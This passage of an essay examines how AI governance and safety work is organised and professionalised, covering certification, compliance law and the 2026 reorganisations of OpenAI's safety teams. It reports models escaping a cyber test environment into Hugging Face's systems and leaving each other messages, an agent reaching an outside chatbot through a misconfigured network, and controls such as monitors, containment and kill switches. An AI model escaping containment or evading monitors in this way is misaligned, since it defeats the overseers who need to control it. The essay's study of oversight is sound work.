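| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits | Assigned responsibility for the system, auditors | Voluntary |

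The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect. Many companies therefore hired staff for duties that do not apply yet.

### A certificate for AI governance

The IAPP started offering AI governance courses in 2023 and held the first exam for its Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate in April 2024. Candidates have two and three-quarter hours to answer 100 questions, 85 of which are scored. Training Camp's *What is AIGP* says the exam has no prerequisites.

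The AIGP syllabus covers the foundations of AI governance, the relevant laws and standards, and how to govern AI development and use. As more countries and states passed AI laws, the IAPP expanded the legal part beyond the EU AI Act. Candidates have to know what an impact assessment is for, but they don't have to train a model or design an experiment. The IAPP's *AIGP candidate handbook* (2024) aims the exam at compliance, risk and legal staff, as well as data scientists, project managers and social scientists. Law firms have also taken up the certification. Kasowitz's *Brandy Worden and Frederick Bingham Gain Preeminent Artificial Intelligence Governance Certifications* announced that a partner and an associate had passed.

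The IAPP does not seem to publish a count of certificate holders. Its *AI governance professionals* (2024) reported that it had sold 10,000 AIGP courses by October 2024, but some buyers never take the exam, and some people pass it without buying the course. Still, 10,000 is about nine times the number of jobs in the 2025 estimate of the AI safety field. Most people who earn a living from AI risk may already fall outside that estimate.

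Sociologists of closure would find the IAPP's certificate odd because it excludes hardly anyone who can pay. ARENA turned away most of its applicants, whereas the IAPP earns more when more people apply. At launch the exam cost $649 for members and $799 for others, according to Global Security Mag's *IAPP Launches New AI Governance Professional Certification*, and the official textbook now costs $95. The certificate better fits Larson's idea of a professional project, an attempt to turn a loose set of tasks into a recognised occupation. In September 2026 Casovan, the head of the IAPP's AI Governance Center, published *AI Governance Skills Framework*, which classifies the work into eight types: policy, governance, technical, product, ethics, risk, legal and assurance. Casovan based the classification partly on job profiles from January to July 2026 and found that many had overlapping responsibilities.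 By defining the jobs, the IAPP is well placed to sell the training for them. It faces competition from ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, which was adding its own AI governance credential by October 2026, according to Maundrill (2026) in *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow*.

### Where AI governance staff sit

*AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (Fuelle and Sentinella, 2025) analysed an IAPP survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries and territories, conducted in spring 2024. Privacy departments had the main responsibility for AI governance in 22 per cent of organisations, and legal and compliance departments had it in another 22 per cent. IT had it in 17 per cent, data governance in 10 per cent, and ethics and compliance in 6 per cent. The most senior AI governance employee reported to the general counsel or head of legal in 23 per cent of organisations,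 to the chief executive in 17 per cent, and to the chief technology officer in 6 per cent.

These figures probably overstate the role of privacy staff, since a privacy association ran the survey. Fuelle also worked for Credo AI, which sells AI governance software. Both organisations gain if employers believe they lack trained staff. In line with that interest, the report found that only 10 of 671 organisations expected to need no more AI governance staff in the next year.

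The survey also found that 67 per cent of respondents whose privacy department led the work were confident of complying with the AI Act, compared with 36 per cent of those whose IT department led it. Fuelle and Sentinella took this as a reason to prefer privacy departments. But lawyers may simply be more confident about law, and the survey did not measure whether anyone complied.

The case studies show more about how a department gets the job. At Randstad, a recruitment company, the legal and data protection department noticed the legal implications of machine learning in 2018 and brought in IT. The programme moved further from IT after the chief technology officer left. Legal staff therefore got the work partly because they saw the problem first and partly because a rival executive had gone. Cohere, which builds its own language models, gave AI governance to a team of safety modelling experts,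 lawyers and product staff. Most of the organisations in the survey probably buy or adapt models, and so have less need for modelling experts.

### How companies help define compliance

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, spent decades studying how American employers responded to civil rights laws. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work without specifying exactly what employers had to do. Personnel managers and lawyers recommended written policies, equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, and employers copied one another. Judges then began to see these structures as signs of fair treatment. In 1998 the US Supreme Court let employers defend themselves against some harassment claims by showing that they had taken reasonable care and that the worker had unreasonably failed to use the complaints procedure.

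Edelman called this **legal endogeneity**, meaning that the organisations a law regulates help decide what the law means. She and her colleagues examined about a thousand federal court decisions and found that judges increasingly accepted such structures without checking whether they worked. Meyer and Rowan had explained why organisations adopt the structures that outsiders expect, and Edelman added that these structures can change those expectations.

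AI law is vague enough for her theory to apply. Signatories of the EU code must provide "appropriate" resources and promote a "healthy risk culture", and the Commission needed a separate report to interpret the commitment. *Mapping and Mitigating the Pains of Responsible Artificial Intelligence Implementation* (Viganò, Hauser and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews, held between June and September 2024, with 11 people who worked on responsible AI in Swiss organisations or advised them. Some found the AI Act too vague for their industry, and one said that companies preferred to wait and see what others did. If every company waits, the first credible template has a good chance of becoming the standard.

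SB 53 goes further, because the state holds each company to a framework the company writes itself. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking this law. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it treated as high risk for cyberattacks, apparently without the safeguards against misalignment that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that those safeguards applied only to models that could also act autonomously for long periods, and that it had complied. This reply resembles the pattern Edelman described, in which organisations help define what it means to comply with an ambiguous law. But SB 53 also gave the watchdog a legal basis for its complaint, since a year earlier OpenAI could have ignored its framework without breaking any state law.

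Her theory fits the EU less well. American judges usually saw a grievance procedure only after somebody sued, and they had few ways to test it. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models directly, so it does not have to accept a well-organised safety department as proof of a safe model. It may not have enough technical staff to do this often.

### How privacy work became paperwork

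The legal scholar Ari Waldman studied a similar process inside technology companies, interviewing scores of engineers, lawyers and privacy staff for *Industry Unbound* (2021). Privacy laws and settlements with regulators required companies to assess risks and keep records. Waldman found that the assessments often became forms to complete before a launch, and that software vendors sold tools for producing the records. Privacy staff mostly believed in their work, but they came to treat risk as the chance that a regulator would penalise the company, and paid less attention to what happened to users.

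Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan had reached a more favorable conclusion in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed leading chief privacy officers and found that vague rules and active regulators had given some of them real influence over business decisions. Both books may be right, since a privacy chief who sits in strategy meetings can easily miss what an engineer does with the form.

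Fuelle and Sentinella describe adding questions about AI to existing privacy assessments as a common practice. IBM gave responsible AI to its Chief Privacy Office, which adapted a system it had built to track privacy assessments and compliance with EU data protection law. Reusing the system saved time, and the staff already knew how to get answers from product teams. But privacy assessments start with what personal data a company collects, why, and who can see it, so they can miss other harms, such as a lonely user becoming dependent on a chatbot that handles every message lawfully.

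### One harm, three jobs

Suppose a company learns that some users talk to its chatbot for hours each day and say they could not cope without it.

A lawyer at a companion chatbot company has to find out which laws apply and document that the company followed them. In the EU, she would write a memo on whether the chatbot manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities, which the AI Act prohibits. She would also check that it tells users they are talking to a machine, which has been required since August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). In California, a law on companion chatbots, SB 243, requires a published protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. From July 2027, operators must also report how often they referred users to crisis services. She can do all of this without learning how many users are dependent on the chatbot.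 California's SB 53 would hardly concern her, because its definition of catastrophic risk starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The product manager has to ship a change. He might add a reminder to take a break or make the chatbot less flattering, then run an experiment to see how many people stop using the chatbot. The long conversations that worry a psychologist probably count as a success in his metrics. If few users leave because of the reminder, he can keep it, but a remedy that reduced dependence would also reduce use.

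A researcher would first have to define dependence and find a way to measure it. In 2025 the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI published a four-week experiment that randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice versions of ChatGPT and to different kinds of conversation. People who used the chatbot more tended to be lonelier and more dependent on it at the end, whichever version they had. But participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Settling this would take a longer trial, and the product manager can't wait for one. The lawyer may not want one either, because the results could become evidence in court that the company knew about the harm.

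These differences come more from the jobs than from the people in them. A psychologist who joined the legal department would soon be writing memos on the AI Act, though their training might improve the memos. Compliance documents can also help researchers. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists "emotional entanglement" as a risk, so a conscientious compliance officer would have to consult someone who studies it.

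In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, more than a million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. The company added emotional reliance to its standard tests for new models, though no rule yet required this. Two months earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company. OpenAI did not say that the lawsuit was the reason for the new test, and it had already been studying the subject. If the lawsuit did contribute, the threat of liability for harm led to a new measurement, whereas companies could have met the rules on paperwork with a protocol and a count of referrals.

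### What a legal duty can give safety staff

Voluntary ethics teams had to persuade product managers to listen, and executives could close them without breaking any rule. A law can give the legal and compliance teams that succeeded them authority over reluctant managers. Engineers also have less reason to dismiss a question about manipulation when a wrong answer could cost the company 3 per cent of its turnover.

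The EU code's rules on resources would also have been useful to OpenAI's Superalignment team, which never received most of the computing power it had been promised. Signatories must give the people responsible for risk enough staff, money, information and computing power, and the company's management bodies must supervise this. Superalignment's leaders could complain to their managers or resign, but a risk executive at a signatory can also say that the company is breaking a commitment that its compliance with EU law partly depends on.

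Research on employment supports this side of the argument. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly (2006) studied 708 American private-sector workplaces over three decades. Diversity training and evaluations did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management. Making somebody responsible, through a dedicated post, a committee or an affirmative action plan, led to the broadest increases. Some programmes also worked better at employers with federal affirmative action duties, where a manager was usually in charge of compliance. Structures like those Edelman studied can therefore change outcomes, and it matters which ones a law requires. The four responsibilities in the EU code look more promising than more compulsory training.

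How well employees are protected from retaliation depends heavily on how the law defines their job. The EU's data protection law forbids companies to dismiss or penalise a data protection officer for doing the job, and lets the officer report directly to top management. The AI Act creates no equivalent post, but according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), the AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers to report violations. California's SB 53 in effect writes the Catastrophic Conception of AI safety into employment law, because its new whistleblower protections cover employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That clearly includes a researcher who tests whether a model can help build a weapon, but probably not one who studies emotional dependence, who would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

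A legal duty does not guarantee an adequate budget. In the IAPP's survey, 64 per cent of respondents thought their AI governance budget was too small to meet their obligations and objectives, and 18 per cent thought it was sufficient. Privacy has had strict laws for years, but the median privacy team had five people in ISACA's 2026 survey of more than 1,800 privacy professionals, down from eight a year earlier. Different people may have answered the two surveys, and software may have replaced some of the work. Still, a company can obey most privacy laws with a smaller team as long as its records are in order.

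### Signs of change in 2025 and 2026

There is clearer evidence that the new duties produced documents than that they changed anyone's research. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53, separate from its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. When it endorsed the bill, Anthropic had said that the requirements would formalise practices it and many other frontier companies already followed. In that case, much of the influence ran from the safety teams to the law. The EU code also drew on frameworks that companies had published since 2023. Researchers had developed the dangerous-capability tests, and under the new rules other people had to describe them to the authorities.

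Incident reporting should be a better test, because companies would often prefer to keep incidents quiet. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from "a company blog post", according to Gao. Developers of the most capable models already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the Commission could not yet punish them for not reporting. If Benifei was right, this duty had not led OpenAI to tell the regulator before it told the public. However, OpenAI may have told the AI Office privately without Benifei knowing.

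Enforcement began soon afterwards. On 24 August 2026 the AI Office sent model providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The law changed safety work at a company if researchers had to run unplanned tests to answer the requests, but it only added paperwork if lawyers could answer from existing files.

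Meta could be a useful comparison because it refused to sign the EU code in July 2025 but still has to obey the Act. It can therefore organise its risk staff differently from the companies that signed. If signatories gave their risk executives more computing power and made them independent of product development, while Meta met the same legal duties without doing either, the code would be a likely reason for the difference. The comparison would need staffing records from before and after August 2025, because Meta was already reorganising its safety staff for other reasons.

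## Safety teams merged into research and product, 2025 to 2026

While compliance staff wrote frameworks for regulators, executives at the frontier laboratories were still deciding which part of the company safety researchers should belong to. OpenAI reorganized most publicly. Between early 2025 and August 2026, it centralized decisions about catastrophic risk in a committee, closed another safety team and put the remaining teams under a research executive. Several people who had led this work left.

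### A committee takes charge of governance

The Preparedness team, which tested models for catastrophic dangers, survived the closures of 2024, but its leaders kept changing. OpenAI moved Madry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024 and replaced him with Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had once run Meta's Responsible AI team. In April 2025 Candela announced that he had left the post a few weeks earlier to become an "intern" in a group working on healthcare, because he wanted to write code again.

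Asked about the change, an OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter about the AI industry, that the company had put "all governance under the Safety Advisory Group", the staff committee that had advised on catastrophic risk since 2023. Sandhini Agarwal chaired it for a one-year term and decided which safeguards a model needed. Several other teams now shared the work of testing models and building the safeguards.

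The advisory committee still had no veto under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, though a board committee now oversaw the leaders' decisions on its advice. The main change was that staff who tested a model for dangerous abilities passed their results to the advisory committee and had less say in what followed. That should make judgements more consistent from one danger to the next, but it can also leave staff unsure who is responsible for what. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were so siloed that they could not tell what OpenAI had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it.

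### The merger of July 2026

OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, after 16 months. The team had taken over some of Brundage's projects when AGI Readiness closed, so those projects lost their team for a second time. Mission Alignment's leader, Josh Achiam, became "chief futurist" and resigned from that post in July.

Also in February, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its plans for advertising in ChatGPT. Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that she feared a business built on what people had confided to a chatbot would find subtle ways to influence them. Moving the safety teams would not have addressed her objection to how OpenAI planned to make money, a limit that corporate ethics staff had also run into years earlier.

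The largest change came in July. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told staff in a memo that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. He had joined in 2021 as a safety analyst and run those teams since 2024.

Before July, Heidecke led the safety systems staff, and Glaese, a vice president of research, led alignment. Afterwards Saachi Jain ran safety systems, at first as interim head. According to Wong in *OpenAI safety head Heidecke to leave firm after reshuffle, says Wired*, Glaese's job expanded to cover both research and safety. Glaese reports to Chen, according to the commentary *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. Someone who tests models for cyberattack skills and objects to a release must now raise the objection with Jain, then Glaese,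 and then Chen, the executive in charge of the research that produced the model.

In August the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, left after less than a year, while OpenAI was replacing much of its leadership before an expected stock market listing. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* lists the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer among that month's departures, and a source told Axios that the company was clearing out underperforming leaders. Agarwal, who had chaired the advisory group, had left in July. Because so many executives left for different reasons, Bakalar's exit alone is weak evidence of another decision against ethics work. It would matter more whether anyone took over her work.

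### The dispute over the Preparedness team

In mid-August the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team at the end of July. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, repeated the report. An OpenAI spokesperson then told Constantin's outlet, The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The *Financial Times* had not withdrawn its report when The Next Web added this reply.

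Both sides agree that OpenAI divided the work by subject among senior staff, but they disagree about whether those staff still form a Preparedness team. Constantin found no sign that anyone had lost a job.

The answer depends partly on what makes a group of employees a team. OpenAI's description is fair if the specialists share a budget and produce one combined assessment of each model, but the *Financial Times* has the better description if they have only their boss, Jain, in common. OpenAI's statement partly supports the newspaper's description, because it mentions leaders for the separate subjects and a head of safety but no head of Preparedness, a post OpenAI had filled in February by recruiting someone from Anthropic. But the company had described preparedness work as spread across several teams in April 2025, when nobody reported that the team had closed, so it may just use the team's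 name loosely.

Constantin argues that no single team now has a full view of a model's risks. Suppose a model scores just below the danger level in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each specialist could reasonably approve it, but a model that can escape its test environment and also improve its own training may be more dangerous than either score suggests. Jain or the Safety Advisory Group could still notice the combination, but they have many other duties. Dividing the work also has advantages. A biologist can judge a biological test better than a general risk expert can, and a cybersecurity specialist probably learns more from working with OpenAI's security staff every day.

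A list of subjects also affects which dangers have a named person in charge. Persuasion was one of the Preparedness team's original subjects, but OpenAI dropped it from the dangers it tracked under the framework in 2025, and the spokesperson's list of research leaders in 2026 did not include it. The subject reappeared in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain to regulators how it meets Californian and European requirements. The dangers that framework covers include "harmful manipulation". The spokesperson's list may be incomplete, and other staff may well study persuasion, but it looks as if the company returned to the problem as a matter of legal compliance after a research team had given it up.

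### Earlier involvement or a separate boss

Chen argued for the merger by writing that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them much more often. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that this had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety" than ever before. He wanted safety staff to have an "earlier and more direct role in shaping key model, product and launch decisions".

The interviews with corporate ethics staff support him, since product teams often consulted them too late to change much. The same problem is likely to arise with a frontier model. If training has rewarded a model for getting around restrictions, someone who discovers this in the last week before release can add a filter or ask for a delay, but someone who helped plan the training might have changed the reward. Merging the teams could also make it easier for safety staff to get computing power, which research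 managers had repeatedly refused to give the Superalignment team.

Critics of the merger argued, according to The Next Web, that a safety team inside research is less independent and has less leverage to delay or block a product. Chen is responsible for producing better models quickly, and he now also has authority over the people who might slow that work. If Jain and a model team disagree, Chen is the boss of both, whereas before the merger a disagreement between safety and research could presumably have gone to someone who ran neither. Even if Chen silences nobody, reviewers who can guess how he will weigh a doubtful result may stop bringing him such results.

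The conflict is greatest over alignment. Glaese now supervises both the alignment researchers, who help determine how a model behaves, and Jain's staff, who help judge whether it behaves safely enough. Anthropic had set up its Alignment Stress Testing team partly to avoid having researchers check their own methods.

Under the EU's code of practice, the senior executive who monitors risk may not also run research or product development. Chen clearly could not fill that role, and whether Glaese could depends on how much of OpenAI's research she runs. OpenAI can still follow the code by giving the task to an executive outside research. That person would need enough information and authority to question Chen's decisions, which is the kind of independence critics of the merger want.

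The two arguments partly rest on different explanations of past failures. If safety staff mostly found problems too late, they should move closer to the research. If they found problems in time but managers overruled them, moving them under those managers would probably make things worse. OpenAI's history contains examples of both, though the 2024 complaints were mostly about resources and priorities.

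### What delays and pauses can tell us

A record of releases that safety staff had delayed or cancelled would be useful evidence, but easy to misread. Suppose OpenAI delayed four releases in the year before the merger and one in the year after. Safety staff might have caught problems earlier, so that fewer models reached their release date with serious faults, or they might have stopped objecting. To tell which, we would need to know how many of the staff's recommendations the company's leaders had rejected, and how many serious problems appeared after release.

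The older arrangement did not prevent hurried releases. In April 2025, when safety systems still had its own head, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing from months to days. OpenAI told Obsolete that such descriptions weren't very fair. The same week, it released GPT-4.1 without a safety report, saying it was not a frontier model. Critics of the merger had little to defend because the separate safety organisation had lacked the power to stop a launch.

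The merger also cannot explain the summer's most prominent accident, the break-in at Hugging Face. It happened early in July, during an internal OpenAI test of models' cyberattack skills. The models reached the internet and left messages for one another through a service that OpenAI ran for fetching software components. OpenAI began treating this as a security incident on 5 July, five days before the press reported Chen's memo. The models therefore escaped before the merger, or at the latest while it was under way.

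The accident does offer some support for integration. OpenAI's safety test depended on research infrastructure that turned out to have a flaw. People who design such tests need to know how the infrastructure works and need someone who can fix it, and a separate reporting line would not have given them either.

On 18 August, after the merger, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest model intended for release. It was also holding back its largest planned training run, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). The company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework because a coming model, Astra, seemed close to the highest danger level for cyberattacks. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level, meaning that with suitable tools it could find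 and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI kept the model but required stronger safeguards for its release.

The second pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October and covered the training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. An agent working on a search exercise had sent questions to an outside chatbot through a badly configured part of the network.

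These pauses show that a company can stop expensive work when its safety staff report to research, but not that the safety staff were the ones who stopped it. The first pause followed a break-in at another company that made headlines worldwide, and almost any organisation would have had to respond. A release that OpenAI delayed because of a warning nobody outside had heard about would be much better evidence for the merger, though OpenAI would have little reason to announce such a delay.

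After the accident, OpenAI also seems to have committed resources that the well-known Superalignment team could not obtain. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the new monitoring adds about 20 per cent in computing overhead. OpenAI had promised Superalignment the same percentage, but the two figures measure different things, since overhead depends on how much work the company monitors. Still, monitoring is a running cost of using the models, so OpenAI can't easily postpone it to a later budget as it did with Superalignment's requests.

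### Reviews before each stage

On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, its fullest description of how a model gets from training to the public. It divides a model's life into research, use by staff and public release. A model can't move to the next stage until a safety review has covered both the model and its safeguards. The summary below draws on a detailed article from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

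| Stage | Where the model works | Main protection | What OpenAI checks before this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | In an isolated environment with no internet access | Containment and monitoring | – |
| Staff use | With access to the internet, internal messages, source code and company systems | Alignment, filters against misuse, monitoring | Whether the model evades restrictions, how it behaves on replayed coding work, how easily people can monitor it |
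| Public release | With many kinds of users and tasks | Alignment, filters, investigations after the event | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks, alerts from staff use, and outside tests of the most capable models |

In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run.

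Chen's argument for early involvement is strong in the case of the review before staff use. Companies have usually tied their safety promises to public release, but a model that employees use can read OpenAI's source code and send messages before then. OpenAI calls the move out of isolation a large change in risk, and a safety team that waited for the launch date would miss it.

The document is less reassuring about independence. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage but does not have to check all of them, and the board's safety committee oversees the process. Staff below the advisory group therefore probably settle many routine cases. If those staff work for Glaese, the merger matters most in cases that never reach the committee.

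Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose a safety incident, and the advisory group decides when people disagree, so these decisions no longer depend on a reviewer's courage. Corporate ethics workers had mostly lacked such a formal route. However, the advisory group consists of OpenAI staff, so the final decision on disclosure can remain inside the company.

Other controls now work without discussion. In the September incident, the monitoring system detected the agent within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. OpenAI has since built a central system called the Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, even if the researcher who wrote the program forgot to include a way to stop it. According to 日本時事新聞, most of that delay comes from stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying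 to remove it.

This work differs from the alignment research that OpenAI advertised in 2023. OpenAI wrote in November that it could not yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research. It therefore uses virtual machines, restricted networks and teams of its own models that look for ways out. Security and infrastructure engineers know how to build most of these. In Abbott's terms, OpenAI had accepted a new diagnosis, that a misbehaving model is also an intruder with access to the company's computers, and the people who could treat that problem gained work. The accident and the models' new abilities explain this change better than the merger does, and it would probably have happened even if Heidecke had kept his job.

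OpenAI also invited in outside organisations whose staff did not report to Chen. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, the company announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from the inside. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project in which its staff work at OpenAI's offices. They study whether the company's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking, and expect to publish their findings.

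Outsiders can criticise a test without risking a promotion, but they depend on the company for access. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Six weeks is also a short time to learn how a large company works. The assessors can tell the public whether a test is good, while a permanent reviewer might also learn which results managers ignored.

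### Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic also lost a safety leader in February 2026, when Mrinank Sharma, the head of Safeguards Research, resigned with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril". According to Scripps News, he also wrote that it had been hard to make sure the organisation's principles truly guided what it did. This resembles the complaints from OpenAI, but he did not describe a closed team or a particular decision, so his one letter is weak evidence about how Anthropic organises its work.

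Anthropic's structure seems to have moved in another direction. In March it announced the Anthropic Institute under Jack Clark, one of its founders. The institute brought together the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities, and the staff who study AI's effects on society and the economy. Its purpose is to inform the public, so these researchers are further removed from work on the next model than OpenAI's testers are. The institute also puts research on catastrophic risk and social harm in one organisation, much as Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommended, although the two kinds of researcher may still work separately.

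By July 2026, Google DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment team had moved closer to Gemini while keeping its leaders and name. So a company can get much of the early involvement Chen wanted without changing who reports to whom. This may be easier for Google DeepMind because the team already belonged to a research organisation with its own safety leader, Anca Dragan.

Meta went furthest in handing reviews to product staff. In May 2025 NPR reported on internal documents describing a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of the company's privacy and risk assessments. Product teams would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an immediate decision from software. Meta said that people would still handle new and complex issues. These reviews cover ordinary product changes as well as AI, so they are a poor comparison with OpenAI's tests for catastrophic risk. But they show where merging can lead, because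 once product staff answer the questions themselves, the company needs reviewers only for cases the questionnaire flags as unusual.

Two former xAI employees told The Verge in February 2026 that staff had become disillusioned with the company's disregard for safety, and one called safety a dead organisation there. Both had left the company and spoke anonymously, so their account may be one-sided. But xAI was already under investigation in several countries over its chatbot Grok, which had produced explicit and antisemitic content after product updates.

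xAI might seem to offer a test of whether a safety department matters, since it had much the same technology as its rivals. But Elon Musk had also wanted Grok to have looser rules than other chatbots. A company with that aim would probably have had more such incidents even with a large safety team, and would have been less likely to hire one.

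## The dispute over who is qualified to make AI safe, 2021 to 2026

On 3 October 2026, two days after OpenAI ended its second pause, *The Atlantic* published "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay by David Robinson. He had spent three and a half years at the company, where he helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but he objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Failures are inevitable under this method, and Robinson believes the stakes grow as the models become more capable, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level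 Safeguards* (2026).

Robinson wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake couldn't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). He also raised the question of what safety staff should know, whereas critics of the July merger had mostly argued about whom they should report to.

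OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage, and said "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It also told Bloomberg that it was tightening security in its research systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. That week it had shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests, which gives the reply some support. But the reply, as reported, did not address whether OpenAI employed the right people.

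Hürriyet Daily News' *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* wrongly called Robinson an engineer in its headline. Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff* describes him as neither a programmer nor a data scientist, and says he led the people who explained OpenAI's models to outsiders. The Org's *David Robinson* lists jobs in law, policy and corporate education. He is therefore a better source on how OpenAI prepared a launch than on how a nuclear plant works.

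In 2021 Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had previously assessed nuclear plants, led the safety evaluation of Codex, OpenAI's first model for writing code. She and several OpenAI colleagues published the method in 2022 as *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*. OpenAI has also advertised for a safety engineer for its robots. The undated advertisement, *Lead Safety Engineer, Robotics*, offers at least $381,000 for someone who knows hazard analysis, safety cases and industrial safety standards, perhaps from work on cars, aircraft or medical devices. Applicants should enjoy influencing engineers "without direct authority", a position familiar to corporate ethics staff. The advertisement suggests that OpenAI understands what safety engineers do, at least where a machine could physically injure someone.

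### What safety engineers learn

A machine learning researcher learns to propose a method, run it on a benchmark and compare the scores. A safety engineer starts with an accident she wants to prevent and works backwards. In fault tree analysis, for example, she asks what could directly cause the accident, then what could cause each of those things. She also works forwards. In failure modes and effects analysis, she lists each component of a machine, the ways it could break, and what would happen next.

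Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues that methods which look for broken parts miss many modern accidents because every component worked as designed. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999, probably because the software registered a jolt from the unfolding legs as a touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The sensors and the software had both worked as specified. Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst asks who or what is supposed to keep the system out of a dangerous state, and what could prevent that.

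Safety engineers also design layers of backup, and spend much of their time checking that the layers are separate. Suppose an AI agent has three safeguards, and each fails once in 100 dangerous situations. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million (0.01³). But if a tenth of each safeguard's failures have a cause that disables all three, such as a fault in a shared login system, the combined rate is about 0.1 × 0.01, or once in 1,000. Nuclear engineers call this common-cause failure. It matters for AI companies because they often use one language model to monitor another, and two models with similar training may well overlook the same trick.

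A third skill is **investigating accidents**. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A machine learning researcher would probably look first at the car's perception software, which detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. The US National Transportation Safety Board examined that too, but it also found that the software did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, that the safety driver was looking at her phone, and that Uber had cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one. The division that ran the cars had no dedicated safety manager. Either a better classifier or a second person in the car might have saved Herzberg.

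Engineers can use a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, to show that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain required safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988. The operator makes a claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence to each. An AI company might claim that an agent will not seriously harm anyone outside the company while staff use it. It would have to argue that the agent can't do such harm, that the controls would stop it, or that the agent can be trusted not to try. Joshua Clymer and colleagues described these three kinds of argument in *Safety Cases* (2024), along with a fourth that relies on the advice of other trustworthy AI systems.

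Critics can attack a particular step in the written argument, which they can't do with a table of test scores because they have to guess why those scores imply safety. OpenAI has since adopted safety cases, even if few of the method's practitioners have moved into AI.

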